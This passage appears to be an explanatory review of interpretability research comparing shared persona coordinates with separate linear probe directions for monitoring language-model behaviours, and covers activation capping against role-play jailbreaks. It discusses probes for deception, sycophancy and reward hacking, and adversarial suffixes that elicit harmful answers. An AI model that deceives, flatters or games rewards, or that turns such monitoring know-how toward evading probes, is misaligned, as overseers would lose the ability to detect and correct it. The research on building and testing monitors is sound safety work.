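The result can also depend on steering strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined vectors that make a model perform a particular task. A vector the size of the naturally occurring change had almost no effect at the layer tested, while the much larger vector researchers normally use changed the answer in both models. A table of effects measured with such large vectors describes how the model responds to steering, but the same directions may act differently when the model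 runs normally. Measuring the effects at several strengths, starting near the natural scale and discarding damaged text, would show how much the pattern depends on pushing the model beyond its usual range.

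## Can a few shared coordinates replace many separate probes?

A few shared coordinates can replace any number of linear probes if the probes' directions lie entirely in the shared subspace. Measured directions usually lie only partly in it, and the part outside it may distinguish a concept from the ones most similar to it.

Suppose m directions lie in an r-dimensional subspace, and the r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Each direction is then vᵢ = Uaᵢ, where aᵢ is a list of r numbers, and its reading on an activation h is

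vᵢ·h = aᵢ·(Uᵀh).

A monitor can therefore compute the r numbers in Uᵀh once per token and get all m readings from them with fixed weights.

Replacing separate probes with r shared coordinates saves little computation. Reading 1,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions takes about 4 million multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters already does roughly 8 billion. The bigger advantage is in training. A new probe has only r weights to learn instead of 4,096, so it should need fewer labelled examples. There are also fewer numbers to store and monitor, whereas 1,000 separate monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of inputs would produce an average of ten false alarms per input.

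### What the coordinates leave out

If a direction vᵢ is only partly in the subspace, then vᵢ = Uaᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is perpendicular to the subspace. A reading computed from the coordinates alone omits eᵢ·h, the remainder's contribution.

For example, suppose the first axis of a plane is the shared coordinate, and a model represents lying as (0.95, 0.32) and writing fiction as (0.95, −0.32). Each direction has 90 per cent of its squared length on the shared axis, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The two directions differ only on the second axis, so the shared coordinate gives the same reading for both. Adding (0, 3) to the activation raises the reading for lying by 0.96 and lowers the reading for fiction by the same amount, but leaves the shared coordinate unchanged. More training data would not help a probe that has only this coordinate tell the two concepts apart.

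The 90 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much of the reading is missing. If activations have a variance of 1 along the shared axis and 9 along the omitted axis, and the two are uncorrelated, the reading for lying has a variance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Half of that comes from the omitted tenth of the direction. If the variance along the omitted axis were 0.1, the omitted part would contribute only about 1 per cent. Even that 1 per cent could matter a lot if it is the only part of the reading that separates lying from fiction.

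Checking how much of the activation lies outside the subspace wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a large remainder is normal. The persona components that Lu and colleagues found accounted for at most about a third of the variance of ordinary chat activations.

### Probes in persona coordinates

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026) tests whether shared coordinates help probes work on unfamiliar data. It builds a small space for each behaviour instead of a general space of hundreds of characters. For deception, Llama 3.2-3B answered ten questions about disclosing awkward facts while playing eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower) and its default self. For sycophancy, it played five flattering characters, five critical ones and the default. The paper averages the activations for each character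 at layer 14, centres the averages and applies PCA.

It uses the results in three ways:

- The contrast vector, a difference of means between the harmful and harmless characters, gives each activation a score without further training.
- The first principal component serves as a score in the same way.
- The top three components give three coordinates for each activation, and a logistic regression learns to classify behaviour from them.

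The baseline is an ordinary logistic regression on the full activations. The five deception and five sycophancy datasets each have 84 to 599 training examples and 22 to 201 test examples. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The contrast vector and the first component were the most consistent of the untrained scores. When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, those using persona coordinates beat ordinary probes for most dataset pairs, with the largest gains where ordinary probes did worst. But they sometimes did worse than ordinary probes when trained and tested on the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and most of the gains from persona coordinates were on transfer between groups.

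These results make sense if ordinary probes rely on details of their training dataset that help on similar examples but reduce accuracy elsewhere. However, the persona coordinates may not explain all of the improvement. A probe on three coordinates has three weights, while an ordinary probe on this model has 3,072, more than the number of training examples in any of the datasets. Almost any sensible restriction might reduce overfitting. The paper compares its coordinates with a random one-dimensional subspace and with principal components of the datasets, but it doesn't try stronger penalties on the ordinary probe's weights.

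The persona prompts also supply information about deception that the ordinary probes did not have. The contrast vector uses the same information but is a separate direction for one behaviour, so its success is not evidence for shared coordinates. The small test sets add further uncertainty. No sycophancy test set had more than 40 examples, and at an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.08 with 40 examples and 0.11 with 22.

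A space built from both deception and sycophancy is a better test of whether the two behaviours share structure. The paper built one from 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters, and its coordinates improved transfer for many pairs of datasets, again mostly where ordinary probes had done badly. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some useful structure, at least in this model. Results from Llama 3-8B broadly agreed, but the paper treats them as secondary because the smaller model's responses determined the axes.

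### Keeping one coordinate above a threshold

Lu and colleagues use a single coordinate, a model's position on the Assistant Axis, as a safeguard. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only when its reading on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. If the reading is −1, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v. This raises the reading to 2 and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to v unchanged. If the reading is 5, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same.

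They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 samples of role-playing and default behaviour, which is close to the average reading for the default Assistant. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, with a separate axis for each layer.

The test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful responses 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave a rate of roughly 26 to 35 per cent. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the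 same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the method may do less well on new prompts.

The axis barely separates "angel" from "demon", so a cap that pulls the model away from one would also pull it away from the other. Capping seems most likely to damage the model's ability to write fiction and do harmless role-play, which the four benchmarks don't measure.

Using the axis as an alarm could cause similar problems. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. An alarm based only on this coordinate would probably flag many harmless conversations with upset users.

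### One direction for each concept

Other researchers keep a separate direction for every concept. In February 2026, MIT News reported on a study in *Science* by Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and others, whose method extracts concepts from language models and activates them. The method uses a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which learns to predict a concept's label from activations. The RFM measures which directions its predictions are most sensitive to, stretches the activation space along those directions, and repeats. The most sensitive direction at the end becomes the concept vector.

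In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same RFM directions could both steer and monitor a model, using four models and 11 tasks such as safety refusal and writing C++ code. For monitoring, they projected the last token's activation onto one direction and trained a classifier on the resulting number. They compared RFM with LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods that each learned one direction per layer by training the model to produce the desired behaviour. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, in per cent.

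| Source of direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 93.0–97.2 | 97.9–99.4 |
| LoRA | 69.8–74.4 | 89.6–97.4 |
| ReFT | 68.2–73.8 | 88.8–96.2 |
| Random | 65.8–68.4 | 86.9–94.8 |

RFM directions worked at almost every layer. But the best-layer results suggest that many of these tasks were easy, since even a random direction reached 87 to 95 per cent accuracy. In the C++ task, for example, the monitor only had to distinguish requests for C++ from requests for Python. The training and test prompts also came from the same sources, so these accuracies don't show how well the monitors would transfer to other datasets.

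LoRA and ReFT directions steered well but were poor monitors on average. When Hsu and colleagues learned a steering strength for each activation, random directions succeeded on 47 to 72 per cent of steering tests, compared with 59 to 88 per cent for RFM directions. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction can serve as a monitor.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite (for example, reward hacking with genuine goal pursuit). Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres, and each direction is a difference of means. The stories cost about $0.48 per pair, so data cost is no longer a strong reason to avoid separate directions.

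These directions generalised well to new kinds of story. When Scherbakov and colleagues left one language out of the extraction, the median AUROC on that language was 0.997 to 0.999. It was at least 0.999 on a genre left out in the same way, and 0.993 to 0.998 on stories by the other language model. A varied dataset may therefore solve some of the transfer problems that persona coordinates are meant to solve.

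The directions also worked on real text. Scherbakov and colleagues searched samples of 128,000 chats and 128,000 web passages for the highest and lowest readings on each direction, then had another language model check the results. The checking model confirmed at least one example of every concept pair in all three model families, and at least 64 examples for 920 to 953 of the pairs. Extreme readings therefore often identify the right concept, but the test didn't measure how many examples the directions miss or how often they would raise false alarms at a practical threshold.

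The AUROC tests compare each concept with its opposite, not with closely related concepts. Reward hacking is probably much easier to distinguish from honest work than from an innocent misunderstanding of the task. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction, so the readings from a thousand directions are not all independent.

Separate directions can still give more specific information. When meaningless-looking suffixes made models answer harmful requests, one of the largest shifts in Qwen3-8B was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. A general coordinate for harmfulness couldn't show this. Steering against the directions that shifted reduced Qwen's average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random directions. In Llama 3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions.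 The attacks, models and scores differ from those in the capping study, so these figures don't show which safeguard is better.

### Removing what other concepts share

Another approach gives each concept its own subspace and removes the variation it shares with other concepts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, begin by subtracting the average of all the class means from every activation. For each concept c, they then compute a matrix S_c that records how far its activations extend in each direction from this centre. For a target concept t, they form

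A = S_t − ρ × (average S_c over the other concepts),

where ρ controls how strongly to penalise shared variation. The leading eigenvectors of A span the concept's subspace. The steering vector is the target's average displacement from the centre, projected onto that subspace.

Suppose the target concept's mean squared activation is 5 along a topic axis and 2 along a concept axis, while the average for other concepts is 5 and 0.5. PCA on the target alone would rank the topic axis first. With ρ = 1 and uncorrelated axes, subtracting the other concepts' average leaves 0 on the topic axis and 1.5 on the concept axis, so the concept axis ranks first.

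Xenos and colleagues tested this by choosing about 90 per cent of the training examples from one topic. The unprojected steering vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting the vector reduced the similarity to 0.071 and recovered most of the lost score, raising it to 0.543 without using topic labels. Deleting the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

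It also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. Some of this advantage came from tuning, but a version with fixed settings (32 dimensions and ρ = 1) still won in 10. Xenos and colleagues tested only steering, and say that using the directions for monitoring would require a separate evaluation.

In the example of lying and fiction, this method would tend to keep the second axis, which persona coordinates would discard. The two sets of results are compatible because detecting harmful behaviour in general benefits from what many kinds of harm have in common, while steering towards one concept benefits from what makes it distinctive. Excluding too much can also make steering worse. It improved as Xenos and colleagues added 5 to 20 other concepts, but got worse with 50. They suggest noise or correlated concepts as the reason, and closely related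 concepts could cause the method to remove part of the target.

### Testing both on the same concepts

None of these studies compares shared coordinates with separate directions using the same concepts, model and labelled examples. Researchers could make this comparison with the stories from Scherbakov and colleagues. They could find shared axes from some families of concepts, then estimate directions for concepts in other families, with and without projecting those directions onto the shared axes.

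The benefit of projecting estimated directions onto shared axes would probably depend heavily on the number of stories. With eight stories on each side, two independent estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, so more than half of each estimate's squared length was noise. Projection might remove much of that noise. With 500 stories on each side, the cosine was above 0.99, so projection would have little noise to remove and could still discard useful information.

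The test examples should include closely related concepts, such as lying and fiction, as well as opposites. Researchers could report how much accuracy each concept loses when they remove the part of its direction that lies outside the shared space. They should also measure false alarms on ordinary conversations and repeat the test on new datasets. If projecting onto the shared space helps when a concept has eight labelled stories but makes related concepts harder to separate when it has 1,000, a monitor could use shared coordinates for concepts that are new or have few labelled examples, and separate directions for the rest.
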